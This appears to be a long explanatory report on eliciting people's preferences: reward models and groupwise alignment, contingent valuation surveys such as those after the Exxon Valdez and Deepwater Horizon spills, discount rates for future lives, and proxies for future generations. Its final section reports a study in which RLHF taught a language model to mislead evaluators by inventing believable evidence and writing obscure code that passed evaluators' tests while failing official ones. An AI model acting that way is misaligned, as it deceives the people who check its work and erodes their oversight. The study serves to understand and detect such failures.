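Where developers can't collect more answers from raters, they can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each chatbot response a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which were which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Using the bottom of each response's range reduced this to 13%, and was only slightly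 less accurate at identifying helpful responses.

### Serving different groups differently

Developers don't have to settle every disagreement if they can give different people different answers. Suppose half the users value only A and half value only B. Any single policy gives an average utility of ½, while giving each half what it wants achieves 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that extends the bound for Nash learning to many groups at once. For every group on a list, including groups that overlap, the distortion is at most about β/2 relative to the best single lottery for that group. The distortion approaches 1 when a group's members share a favourite option and the limits on training allow it.

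The method needs only one comparison per person, but developers must name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, both during and after training. Small groups need more data, because the number of people required grows in inverse proportion to a group's share of the population. The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Brodkey and colleagues tried the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. They looked at six groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse than random choice for that group. The simulated comparisons always favored the coffee the person had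 rated higher. The bound gives no guarantee in that case, so the method's good result is due more to the data than to the theorem.

Most of the distant outcomes in public decisions are shared. Coffee drinkers can each have their own cup, but the town can build only one store or none, and everybody living there in the year 5000 will get the same result. Grouping people can therefore show who would lose from a decision, but it can't spare them the loss.

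### People who cannot be asked

Every theorem here starts from a list of people who answer questions. If all the living voters want the store, a rule that respects unanimity must accept it, whatever the store does to people in three thousand years. Future people, infants and animals affect the result only as far as the voters care about them.

The town could appoint proxies to vote on behalf of future residents, but it would first have to decide how many votes they get. If the town keeps its 10,000 inhabitants, about 100 generations, or a million people, will live there before the year 5000. If the proxies cast one vote for each of these people, they would hold 99% of the votes and the living would rarely affect the result, but if they cast a single vote for all of them, the proxies would almost never affect it. Arrow's theorem and the Borda result apply to any list of voters, so they can't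 be used to decide how many votes the proxies should get.

The decision may also change who the future residents are. A store brings jobs, so different families move in and different couples meet. After a few centuries, hardly anyone alive in the town would have existed if it had refused the waste. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A proxy for the people who will exist if the town accepts the store can't easily say that they would be better off if it refused, because then they would never have been born. Giving them a vote means first deciding whether existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing. A proxy could instead speak for whoever lives there, but that replaces particular people's preferences with a judgement about which lives are better.

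Proxies also have to know what the people they represent want. Their votes depend on their beliefs about both the containers and the preferences of strangers, and if a thousand proxies rely on the same wrong forecast, they will all make the same mistake. Proxies waver because they are unsure, not because future people care little, so their inconsistency cannot be used to measure how strongly future people feel. Opponents of the store could point to leaks, and supporters to the prosperity it would leave behind. Both could claim to speak for people in the year 5000, who cannot correct them.

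Animals raise some different problems. A hen exists now and can choose between two kinds of floor, and a farmer could make the door to one of them heavier to see how hard she pushes. This is better evidence about strength of preference than most human surveys provide. But she can't choose between two farming laws, so a proxy has to work out what each law would do to hens and how much they would mind. The proxy also has to put the hen's utilities on the same scale as a person's, and, as with two people, their choices don't determine that scale.

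A proxy vote requires the fewest assumptions when it concerns needs that hardly vary. We know that the town's residents in the fiftieth century won't want radiation sickness, even if we know nothing about their tastes, but we can only guess whether they would rather inherit a forest or a museum on top of the store.

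## Surveys that ask the public to value things they will never see

For about half a century, economists have asked members of the public what they would pay to protect animals they will never see and places they will never visit. Each answer is an amount of money that implies a ranking of outcomes. A woman in Ohio who would pay $30 to prevent an oil spill in Alaska ranks a world where she has $30 less and there is no spill above one where she keeps the money and the spill happens. If she never goes to Alaska, the $30 is the only difference she will observe directly.

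### Existence value

Economists used to value nature mainly for its uses, such as timber and fishing. In his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered", John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued that people may also value a unique landscape simply because it exists. Economists now call this existence value or passive-use value. *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50*, published in the institute's magazine, Resources (2017), calls his article a landmark in environmental economics.

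Markets reveal very little about how much people value things they never use. An economist can estimate what fishing is worth to anglers from what they spend on boats and travel, but a woman in Ohio who is glad that Alaska has sea otters buys nothing as a result. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) note in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that economists often say this passive use leaves no behavioral trace.

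Leaving existence value out of a calculation treats it as zero, which can change the total enormously. In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, compares an estimate of about $4 million for cancelled recreation with one of about $3 billion for lost passive use.

### From a scenario to a price

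The larger figure came from contingent valuation, a type of stated-preference survey that sets up an imaginary market for something nobody sells. An interviewer describes a problem, a government plan to deal with it, and a way of paying for the plan. The payment method, which economists call the payment vehicle, is usually a tax, so that nobody can expect to benefit without paying. The interviewer then names a cost, chosen at random for each respondent, and asks whether the respondent would vote for the plan.

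A yes-or-no vote gives people a reason to answer honestly, but only if they think the survey might count. Suppose the plan is worth $50 to the woman in Ohio. If she thinks the government might act on the survey and would then collect the tax, she does best by voting yes to a tax of $30 and no to a tax of $80. If the interviewer instead asked for the most she would pay, she could say $1,000 to help the plan succeed, or $5 in the hope of a lower tax. If she is sure that nobody will act on the survey, she has no reason to answer even the yes-or-no question carefully.

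The State of Alaska paid for a survey of this kind after the spill. Carson and colleagues spent 18 months developing it, and their interviewers spoke to 1,043 people across the United States, about 75% of those eligible. Almost half of the 40-minute interview went on explaining the situation. Respondents learned that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no bird species was in danger of extinction, and that the populations should recover within three to five years. They heard that two Coast Guard ships could escort every tanker through the Sound for the next ten years and prevent a second spill like the first. The interviewer also listed some good reasons for voting against the plan. The votes were as follows:

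| One-time tax per household | Voted for the escort ships |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

An economist can get a minimum for the average value from these votes without guessing anyone's exact limit. The 34% who accepted $120 value the plan at $120 or more, so they count as $120. The difference between the last two rows implies that another 16% would pay $60 but not $120, so they count as $60. Continuing down to those who refused even $10, and who count as zero, gives

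0.342 × $120 + 0.163 × $60 + 0.011 × $30 + 0.157 × $10 ≈ $53.

Interviewers also asked everyone about a second amount, higher for those who had voted yes and lower for the rest. Fitting smooth curves to both answers gave a median of about $30 and a mean of $79 or $97, depending on the curve. Carson and colleagues multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion. They chose the median out of caution; the lowest defensible mean would have given $4.9 billion. The choice is more than technical, because the median is roughly the highest tax that a majority would accept and, like any majority vote, doesn't reflect how strongly the people on each side feel.

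Exxon settled the governments' claims for $1 billion in damages, on top of the more than $2 billion it had spent on cleanup and restoration.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had meanwhile hired its own economists. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers in two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire nets over the ponds would protect them. Depending on the version, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Shoppers then wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets through higher prices.

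The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the method to pass such a simple test. The $8 difference between the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird groups has a margin of error of about $29 either way, so the samples can't rule out a modest effect. But they do rule out a doubling, let alone a hundredfold increase. This failure to respond to quantity is called scope insensitivity.

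Defenders of contingent valuation make some good criticisms of the study. It took shoppers 10 to 12 minutes, it asked an open question that gave them no particular reason to be accurate, and the researchers had to discard 29% of the answers. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, say that even the largest number of birds was under 2% of the population, so a shopper who cared only about the population's survival might have seen little difference between the versions. That shopper should have offered almost nothing in every version, but the typical shopper offered $25.

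In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a result similar to the bird study's. They asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others what they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which are only one part of preparedness. The two groups offered about the same amount. Kahneman and Knetsch called this a perfect embedding effect, because the smaller good is embedded in the larger one. They suggested that people were buying moral satisfaction, which a contribution to either cause would provide.

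"Embedding" now covers several effects, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys* points out that only some of them conflict with economic theory. For example, people offer less for rescue equipment if they have just been asked about disaster preparedness as a whole. Carson argues that theory predicts such order effects. Someone who has agreed to pay for one good has less money left for the next, and may need it less, just as a person who has bought an umbrella will pay less for another. This explanation is reasonable when the same person values several goods in turn, but it doesn't explain the bird results, because each shopper heard about only one number of birds.

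### Scope tests

The bird study and the Alaska survey gave conflicting evidence, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether to accept such surveys as evidence of damages. It asked for advice from a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-run surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, including lost passive use. It set strict conditions, such as random sampling, in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote and an accurate description of the plan. Bateman et al. (1995) list others, including a "no answer" option and a reminder of what else people could do with the money. The panel also wanted evidence that answers respond to the size of what people are valuing. Robert Johnston and colleagues repeated this recommendation in their 2017 guidelines for stated-preference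 research.

A scope test checks whether people will pay more for a larger amount of a good. In an internal test, the same person values both the smaller and the larger amount. This is fairly easy to pass, because someone who has just offered $25 to save 2,000 birds can see that she should offer more for 20,000. In an external test, different people value each amount, and none of them knows what the others were told. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in a 2010 foreword to Desvousges and colleagues' book that external tests are more demanding than shopping, since shoppers can compare the alternatives on the shelf.

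The most expensive external test so far followed the 2010 spill from BP's Deepwater Horizon well in the Gulf of Mexico. Economists working for the US government spent more than three years designing a survey, and interviewers then visited 3,656 people at home. They told everyone that another spill would happen within 15 years and described a programme that would prevent its effects. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others heard about all of these and also about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The results appeared in 2017:

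| One-time tax per household | Voted for, smaller set of harms | Voted for, larger set of harms |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level it was higher when the set of harms was larger. The minimum average value per household was $136 for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Multiplying $153 by about 113 million households gives $17.2 billion.

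This is much better evidence than the mall study, but it has two weaknesses. The $17 difference is a little under twice its standard error, so its size is quite uncertain, although the difference in votes has the same direction at all five prices. The total also depends heavily on the 28% who accepted the highest tax, who contribute 0.281 × $435, or about $122 of the $153. Critics trust those votes least, and some people do seem to agree to whatever amount they hear. In one of their own experiments, Desvousges and colleagues found that 34% of people said yes when offered a programme at $1,000, while only 4% named more than $1,000 when asked for the most they would pay.

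Passing a scope test shows that answers move in the right direction, but not that they move by the right amount. Nobody can say in advance how much more a household should pay to save the dolphins as well as the birds. If each additional harm matters less than the last, an increase of either 12% or 80% could be correct.

Economists often describe the size of the response by its elasticity, roughly the percentage change in payment when the quantity rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means payments double when the quantity doubles. The averages in the bird study give an elasticity of about 0.02, so doubling the number of birds would raise payments by less than 2%. Chung (2025) found far more sensitivity after showing people remote ecosystems in virtual reality or on video. The elasticities were 0.588 and 0.576, so doubling the quantity would raise payments by about half. Overall, people who used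 virtual reality were no more sensitive to quantity than those who watched video. Among virtual reality users, those who found the scene more realistic responded more to quantity, though Chung calls this analysis exploratory.

The overall record is better than the bird study suggests. Carson reviewed 22 studies in 1997 and found that four showed no response to scope. In 2026, economists reported that people valuing improvements on an abstract biodiversity scale passed both internal and external scope tests under two of three ways of framing the area involved. The effect of framing is a reason for caution, because describing the area differently doesn't change the animals in it.

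### Adding-up tests

Critics have asked for a harder test. Suppose a household would pay $60 to clean one lake and, once that lake is clean and paid for, another $40 to clean a second. It should then be willing to pay $100 for both. In an adding-up test, researchers put each of these three questions to a separate group and check whether the first two answers add up to the third. If the third group offered only $65 for both lakes, the survey would pass a scope test, since $65 is more than $60, but fail the adding-up test by $35.

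Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argue that surveys need to pass such tests to be credible because there are no market prices to compare their results with. They knew of no survey that had passed. In 2015 Desvousges and two other economists reported another failure. A critic has questioned their data and how they ran the survey, so the fault may lie with that study rather than the method. The test is also hard for respondents, because the group that values the second lake has to imagine that the first is already clean. People who don't quite manage this will offer too much.

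Even perfect results on scope and adding-up tests would not show that people's answers reflect values they held before the survey. Suppose a man who has never thought about waterfowl decides on the spot to offer one cent per bird. He would offer $20 for 2,000 birds and $200 for 20,000, and he would pass both tests. His answers would be consistent because he multiplied the same amount per bird, and they would be just as consistent if he had picked two cents.

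### Attitudes, inventions or preferences

Diamond and Hausman think that respondents mostly express an attitude, such as approval of protecting wildlife, and that the dollar amount has little to do with what the plan is worth to them. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested a version of this idea. They showed people one-sentence descriptions of problems and of what could be done about them. Some people said how much they would contribute, while others rated their opinion of the plan or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The stated contributions ranked the problems in much the same order as the ratings did, as one would expect if both expressed the same attitude. But people may also approve most strongly of the plans they value most, so the similarity doesn't rule out real preferences.

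The Alaska survey contains clearer evidence that some people voted on fairness rather than wildlife. About 18% of respondents said without being asked that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they were willing to pay much less than similar people who didn't say this. Removing the effect of this objection in the statistical model raised median willingness to pay from $30 to $37.

Moral satisfaction probably isn't the whole explanation for insensitivity to quantity. In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) report 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit that explanation, or the idea that people set aside a fixed budget for each kind of cause. They favour a simpler one, that people respond to the most prominent feature of a question and neglect the rest. The shoppers would have responded to the fact that birds were dying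 and neglected how many. Bishop (2018) adds that embedding also occurs with private goods and in real transactions, where feeling good about a contribution is an unlikely motive. This partly defends the surveys, since ordinary buying has the same flaw, but it does less to defend the numbers they produce.

In the best-known experiments by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose between a bet that would probably pay a little and a bet that might pay a lot. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a settled ranking, both questions should have produced the same order. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often build their preferences while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, makes the same point more bluntly, saying that respondents are "inventing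 their answers on the fly".

The Alaska data can be read this way too. When interviewers named $60 as the first price, 51% of people accepted it. In the group that first heard $30, only 26% went on to accept $60. Carson and colleagues say that people who had heard the lower price may have suspected that the government would waste the extra money. That is quite possible, but people may also have had no firm idea what escort ships were worth to them and taken the first price as a hint. The behaviour fits both explanations, as it did with the commuter on the coast road.

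Carson's general reply is that different questions give people different incentives, so a sensible person might answer them differently without making anything up. He adds that market researchers and experimental economists run into the same inconsistencies. He argues that a careful survey that proposes a compulsory tax and has a real chance of affecting policy is much like an advisory referendum, and that economists don't dismiss referendums just because voters have never seen what they are voting on.

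Several patterns in the Alaska survey support him. People would pay more if they were richer or expected a second spill to be worse than the first, and less if they doubted that the escort ships would work. Only 3 of the 1,043 accepted a price above 2% of their income. When another organisation repeated the survey two years later, it got almost identical estimates. So the answers weren't random, and most people seem to have been thinking about the plan. But the similar estimates are weaker evidence than they seem about where the preferences came from, because similar people given the same interview material should produce the same result even if they build their preferences from that material.

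The argument about incentives has a similar limit. A compulsory tax gives the woman in Ohio a reason to report her preference truthfully, but it can't create one if she has none, and some people may have gaps in their rankings. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026) field-tests a way to reward truthful answers that doesn't depend on people believing the survey matters. That would help with respondents who don't trust the government to listen, but not with those who are making up their minds during the interview.

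Making up one's mind during an interview isn't necessarily bad, since few people would want jurors to reach a verdict before the trial. But it gives more influence to whoever writes the questionnaire. Carson and colleagues showed respondents photographs of living animals but none of oiled birds, because they wanted any error to lower the estimate. They also told respondents that no bird species was at risk of extinction, after focus groups showed that people cared about this. Both decisions were careful and fair, but a less scrupulous team could have made different ones, and respondents would have had no way to tell.

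### What nobody can check

When a good can be sold, researchers can compare what people say they would pay for it with what they do pay. In three early experiments with deer-hunting permits, surveys overstated real payments by 25% in one, by 33% in another, and not at all in the third. Boyle's foreword cites a review of 28 studies in which the median overstatement was 35%. He argues that this gives contingent valuation a known error rate, which US courts look for in scientific evidence. Doshi, in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, considers testability and error rates the hardest part of the legal case to make.

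Doshi seems closer to the truth, at least for things people will never see. Hunters know what a day's hunting is like and have paid for it before. Boyle himself says the early comparisons with real sales couldn't show how accurate a survey is when it includes passive-use values, because the true value can never be observed. The average error is 35% for goods that researchers can sell, but it may be much larger or smaller for sea otters.

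Real payments would not settle the matter either, because repeated choices improve people's judgement only when they learn from the results. A diner who pays too much for a bad meal finds out by eating it and goes elsewhere next time. If the woman in Ohio actually paid $30 for escort ships, her payment would show that she was willing to part with the money, but she would never experience the result and so could not learn from it whether she had paid too much.

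Hausman concludes that until these problems are solved, such surveys should have "zero weight" in public decisions. He would leave the decision to legislators, or to experts who estimate the cost of repairing the damage. But when nothing can bring back the same birds, somebody has to decide how much new habitat would make up for losing them. Carson and colleagues point out that this depends on how much people valued what they lost. Legislators and experts can't check their answers against experience any more than the public can. *From Hopeless to Curious?*, a 2013 reply to Hausman, argues that dismissing the method is unwarranted, without claiming that its defenders have won. The OECD still describes validity as the central debate.

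For now, the surveys are most convincing on broad questions. The Alaska and Gulf surveys are both strong evidence that Americans place some value on distant wildlife, but neither can show that the right figure is $30 rather than $60. This evidence may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to require escort ships that cost far less than either figure implies. A court that has to set damages needs a more precise figure than anyone knows how to provide.

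The facts in a survey are easier to test than the values. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Coast Guard introduced escorts much like those the interviewers had described. A tanker leaving Valdez later had trouble with its steering and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort ship pushed it away. The incident is good evidence that the ships can do what respondents were told they would do, but it doesn't show whether $30 was the right price for the woman in Ohio.

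## Surveys and experiments on preferences about the far future

The Alaska survey concerned a spill in the next ten years, a period most respondents could expect to survive. When an outcome is a century away, the respondents will be dead by then and the people affected have not yet been born. Researchers usually use a discount rate to describe how much such a delay matters. The rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls with each additional year of delay. At a rate *r*, saving one life today is worth as much as saving e^(*rT*) lives in *T* years.

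### A hundred lives now or more lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In one version, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years. The government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. The first would save the 100 now and the second would save the 200 later. Interviewers then raised the later number for people who had chosen the present, lowered it for the rest, and asked again. The delay varied between households, with these median results:

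| Delay | Future lives worth one life today | Discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

Support for the present programme fell steadily as the future one saved more people, so the answers passed an external scope test and respondents were clearly paying attention to the numbers. But they disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. With a delay of 100 years, 47% still preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. Very few respondents can have held a view close to the median of 44 to 1, since half were above that ratio and nearly all of those were also above 70 to 1. At every delay, about 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer people.

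The rates also fall as the delay grows. If people applied the five-year rate to a whole century, they would value one life today as much as about 20 million lives in 100 years. A falling rate is less extreme but can make plans unstable. Suppose a town's residents hold the median views and must choose between saving 100 people in 50 years and 700 people in 100 years. Measured in lives today, the options are worth 100/11, or about 9, and 700/44, or about 16, so they choose the 700. Fifty years later, the residents reconsider using the same rates. The 100 now count in full, while the 700 are worth 700/11, or about 64, so the residents switch to saving the 100, even though they have learned nothing new about either group.

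The medians come from different households, so they don't prove that any one person would switch. But Baron (2000), in *Can We Use Human Judgments to Determine the Discount Rate?*, found that people's judgements about discount rates were internally inconsistent. This weakens the argument of some economists, who had cited such judgements as a reason for governments to use lower rates at longer delays.

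Another problem is that respondents' choices may reflect their beliefs about what will happen as well as how much they value future lives. In one of the polls, Cropper and colleagues asked people who had always chosen the present programme why. About 32% said that one should live day by day, but 31% said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. The last two reasons are beliefs about what will happen. Someone who valued every life equally, but expected medicine to rescue 43 of every 44 future victims anyway, would give the median answer for 100 years. The survey can't distinguish this person from someone who thinks that future people matter much less.

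### The same choice in other words

In 2003, a researcher gave 401 people several versions of the choice between saving present and future lives. The discount rates implied by their answers varied widely with the wording, and in many versions people showed no preference for the present generation. For example, most people said that one death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad, which implies a discount rate of zero.

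The study also compared choosing with matching, in which people state how many future lives would be worth 100 lives now. Matching produced lower discount rates. One possible reason is that people asked to choose between 100 lives now and 200 later infer that the later lives should count for less, since otherwise there would be little point in asking. Experiments with money suggest that people do take such cues from questions. Participants were more patient when the immediate sum started high and fell from question to question than when it started low and rose, although the sums were the same. Both results fit the idea that people construct some preferences while answering.

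This makes it hard to defend any single elicited rate. Suppose a regulator will spend up to $9 million to prevent a death today. At the 3.8% rate from the telephone survey, it would spend about $200,000 to prevent a death in 100 years. At the zero rate from the other wording, it would spend the full $9 million. Averaging the two rates wouldn't help, because the average would depend on how many versions of each question the researchers happened to include.

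The wordings suit different purposes. Asking how bad an earlier and a later death are comes closer to asking about values alone, because it leaves out whether technology will prevent the later one. But it may also invite polite answers, since few people want to tell an interviewer that a death matters less because it happens later. Asking people to choose forces them to give something up, but their answers then also depend on their forecasts.

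Another approach is to tell participants the odds. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 5,095 Americans chose between saving fewer people now and possibly saving more in a later generation. Someone who counted all lives equally and cared only about the expected number saved would prefer any chance above 10% of saving ten people to saving one for certain. Participants gave less weight to future lives as the odds got worse, and also as the generation became more distant. So uncertainty probably doesn't explain all of the discounting, unless participants doubted the stated odds more for distant generations.

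The public may favor its own generation less than the telephone survey suggests. In a British survey of nearly 10,000 people, respondents chose among policies that divided health benefits or flood protection differently among their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Only a minority picked the policy that did most for their own generation. But the later generations include people respondents know and love, so the result may not extend to strangers in the year 5000.

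People also seem to differ systematically. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of whether someone expresses equal concern for different generations. Those who did were more likely to endorse altruism and utilitarianism, and cared more about how others would remember them. This is some evidence that the answers reflect a real attitude, but we can't infer from that attitude how many future lives someone would trade for one present life.

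In *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024) designed an experiment in which people decide how many meals for the homeless and how much clean water a donation will provide now or in twenty years. Participants have a reason to take the question seriously because their choices have real consequences. However, they would still have to guess how much homeless people will need the meals in twenty years, and an experiment that requires waiting for the donation to arrive can't be used for delays of several centuries.

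### What economists put into a discount rate

Governments that evaluate long-lived projects mostly take their discount rates from economists. Parfit (1981) thought discounting people's welfare was indefensible, because timing is morally neutral in itself. He pointed out that at 5% a year, an effect next year counts for more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years. But he could accept discounting future money on the grounds that future people may be richer and so gain less from an extra pound.

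A formula called the Ramsey rule separates the two reasons:

discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth rate)

Pure time preference is the rate at which society cares less about people's well-being just because it comes later. The elasticity measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

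Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked economists who had published on the subject for each of these components, and separately for the rate they would recommend for public projects lasting more than a century. They received figures from 185 people:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Elasticity | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
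| Growth in consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 0% to 10% |

At the median figures of 1.6% growth and an elasticity of 1, people in 200 years would consume about 24 times as much as we do, and an extra pound would be worth about 4% as much to them as to us. The median pure time preference of 0.5% would reduce the weight on their well-being only to 37%. Most of the discounting therefore comes from a forecast that people will be much richer. If growth stopped, this part of the discounting would disappear, and if people became poorer, it would become a reason to give them more weight than ourselves.

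The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% of the experts gave a figure of 0.1% or less. The long tail of higher answers led Drupp and colleagues to reject an earlier claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero. Pure time preference is a value judgement, so observation can't show that an expert chose the wrong rate, as it eventually can with a growth forecast. Knowing more economics doesn't obviously give someone a better claim to make that judgement on behalf of everyone else.

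The experts seem to have known that the formula leaves things out. Applying it to each expert's own figures gives an average rate of 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the average they recommended. Experts who commented on uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who commented on environmental scarcity about 1 point lower. The adjustment for scarcity matters for the nuclear waste vote, because a 24-fold increase in wealth would not make radiation sickness proportionally easier to bear.

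Drupp and colleagues find a surprising degree of consensus, since 92% of the experts would be comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. Over 200 years, however, those two rates give very different results:

- At 1%, a benefit counts for 1/1.01^200, or about 0.14 of its size.
- At 3%, it counts for 1/1.03^200, or about 0.003 of its size.

Benefits of £1 million in 200 years are worth about £137,000 today at the first rate and £2,700 at the second. Applying even 1% to lives becomes absurd over the roughly three thousand years until the town's possible leak, because one death today would count for as much as about nine trillion deaths then, far more people than have ever lived. Choosing a constant rate that looks moderate over thirty years can therefore settle a question about distant people before anyone has considered what might happen to them.

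### Speaking for people in 2060

Some researchers ask people to answer on behalf of later generations, as the Future Design movement does in Japan. In a laboratory version that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues reported in 2017, groups of three chose between two sums of money. The larger sum reduced what later groups could earn. When one member had the task of negotiating for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the smaller sum, compared with 28% when nobody did.

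In the town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to plan as themselves and others to plan as people living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated a common plan. Those planning as residents of 2060 were more willing to propose slow and difficult projects, while those planning as themselves focused on the town's existing problems.

The laboratory result shows that assigning someone a role can change a group's decision, but it is less clear that anyone's preferences changed. The negotiator may have just done the job the experimenters assigned. More recent Future Design work presented by the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2025) includes a task that measures people's discount rates and a question about whether they would pay for climate measures that benefit future generations. Asking such questions before and after a role-play, with people answering as themselves, would help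 show whether their preferences changed or they were only playing the role.

A deeper objection is that role-play, like any proxy vote, elicits guesses about what future people will want instead of their actual preferences. This hardly matters in the laboratory, where everyone knows that later groups want more money. But a resident of Yahaba who thinks that people in 2060 will miss the rice fields may be projecting her own feelings onto them.

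Role-play is useful even if participants guess wrong, because it makes them spend an afternoon on consequences they would otherwise have ignored. Some of those consequences are predictable, such as a water pipe that will need replacing in 2050.

### Deliberation and reflection

Deliberative assemblies give people time and evidence before asking them to answer as themselves. In 2016, South Australia's government asked a jury of about 350 citizens whether the state should store other countries' high-level nuclear waste. The jurors heard from expert witnesses over several weekends, and about two thirds then said the state should not pursue the plan under any circumstances. Their reasons included doubts about the economic forecasts, distrust of the government's ability to manage the project, and the lack of consent from Aboriginal people.

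These are better reasons than most people could give in a fifteen-minute telephone call, but few of them concern how much a person living three thousand years from now matters. Jurors could have voted no because the economic forecasts looked weak, whether or not they cared about distant generations. Deliberation helped the jurors understand the decision, but it did not isolate their preferences about its most distant results.

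Other researchers have asked whether people would let a process of reflection determine an AI's values. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, they surveyed 1,000 Americans about three imagined AI systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. Respondents said how each system should get its instructions and how much they would trust it under five arrangements. The company could decide what the AI does, or the AI could follow its users' values, ask a wide range of people, do what its users would do after thinking for a very long time, or consider many possible outcomes and choose what it believed best for society.

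Leaving the choice to the company was very unpopular. Following the users' values was popular for the assistant and the robot, but much less so for the government adviser, whose advice would affect everyone. The most popular approach overall was to consider many outcomes and choose the best for society, and arrangements that involved reflection were generally more popular than those that didn't. The researchers took this as a sign that people might accept AI systems designed to work out better values over time, instead of systems with today's values fixed in them.

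The descriptions made this easy to accept. Respondents read that the assistant was extremely wise, understood people's emotions and was very good at following the intent of its instructions, which removes most of the usual reasons for distrust. The winning arrangement also referred to the best outcome for society without saying what makes an outcome best. Two people with opposite views on abortion could both choose it, each expecting the AI to agree with them, and their agreement would be as fragile as Ann and Bob's. The researchers mention that believers from rival denominations would happily let God settle their moral disputes, because each expects God to be on their side. A harder test would be to tell respondents that the AI had reflected and reached a conclusion they reject, and then ask whether the AI should act on that conclusion.

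## Experiments in which evaluators cannot see the results they judge

Nobody can check people's answers to a survey about the year 5000, because nobody knows the right ones. Researchers who study feedback on AI systems avoid this problem by choosing a fact they already know, such as how a story ends or whether a program works. They hide it from the person giving feedback and count how often that person gets it wrong.

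### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked 35 people to check a language model's answers to questions about long stories. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators had three minutes and could consult the story, which was thousands of words long. Ten students with programming experience similarly checked computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Everyone judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

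| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories; reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories; reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

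RLHF barely changed how often the model was right. With the first reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so the rise was not due to less effort. The trained model invented more believable evidence and wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs. In one example, its program failed most of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

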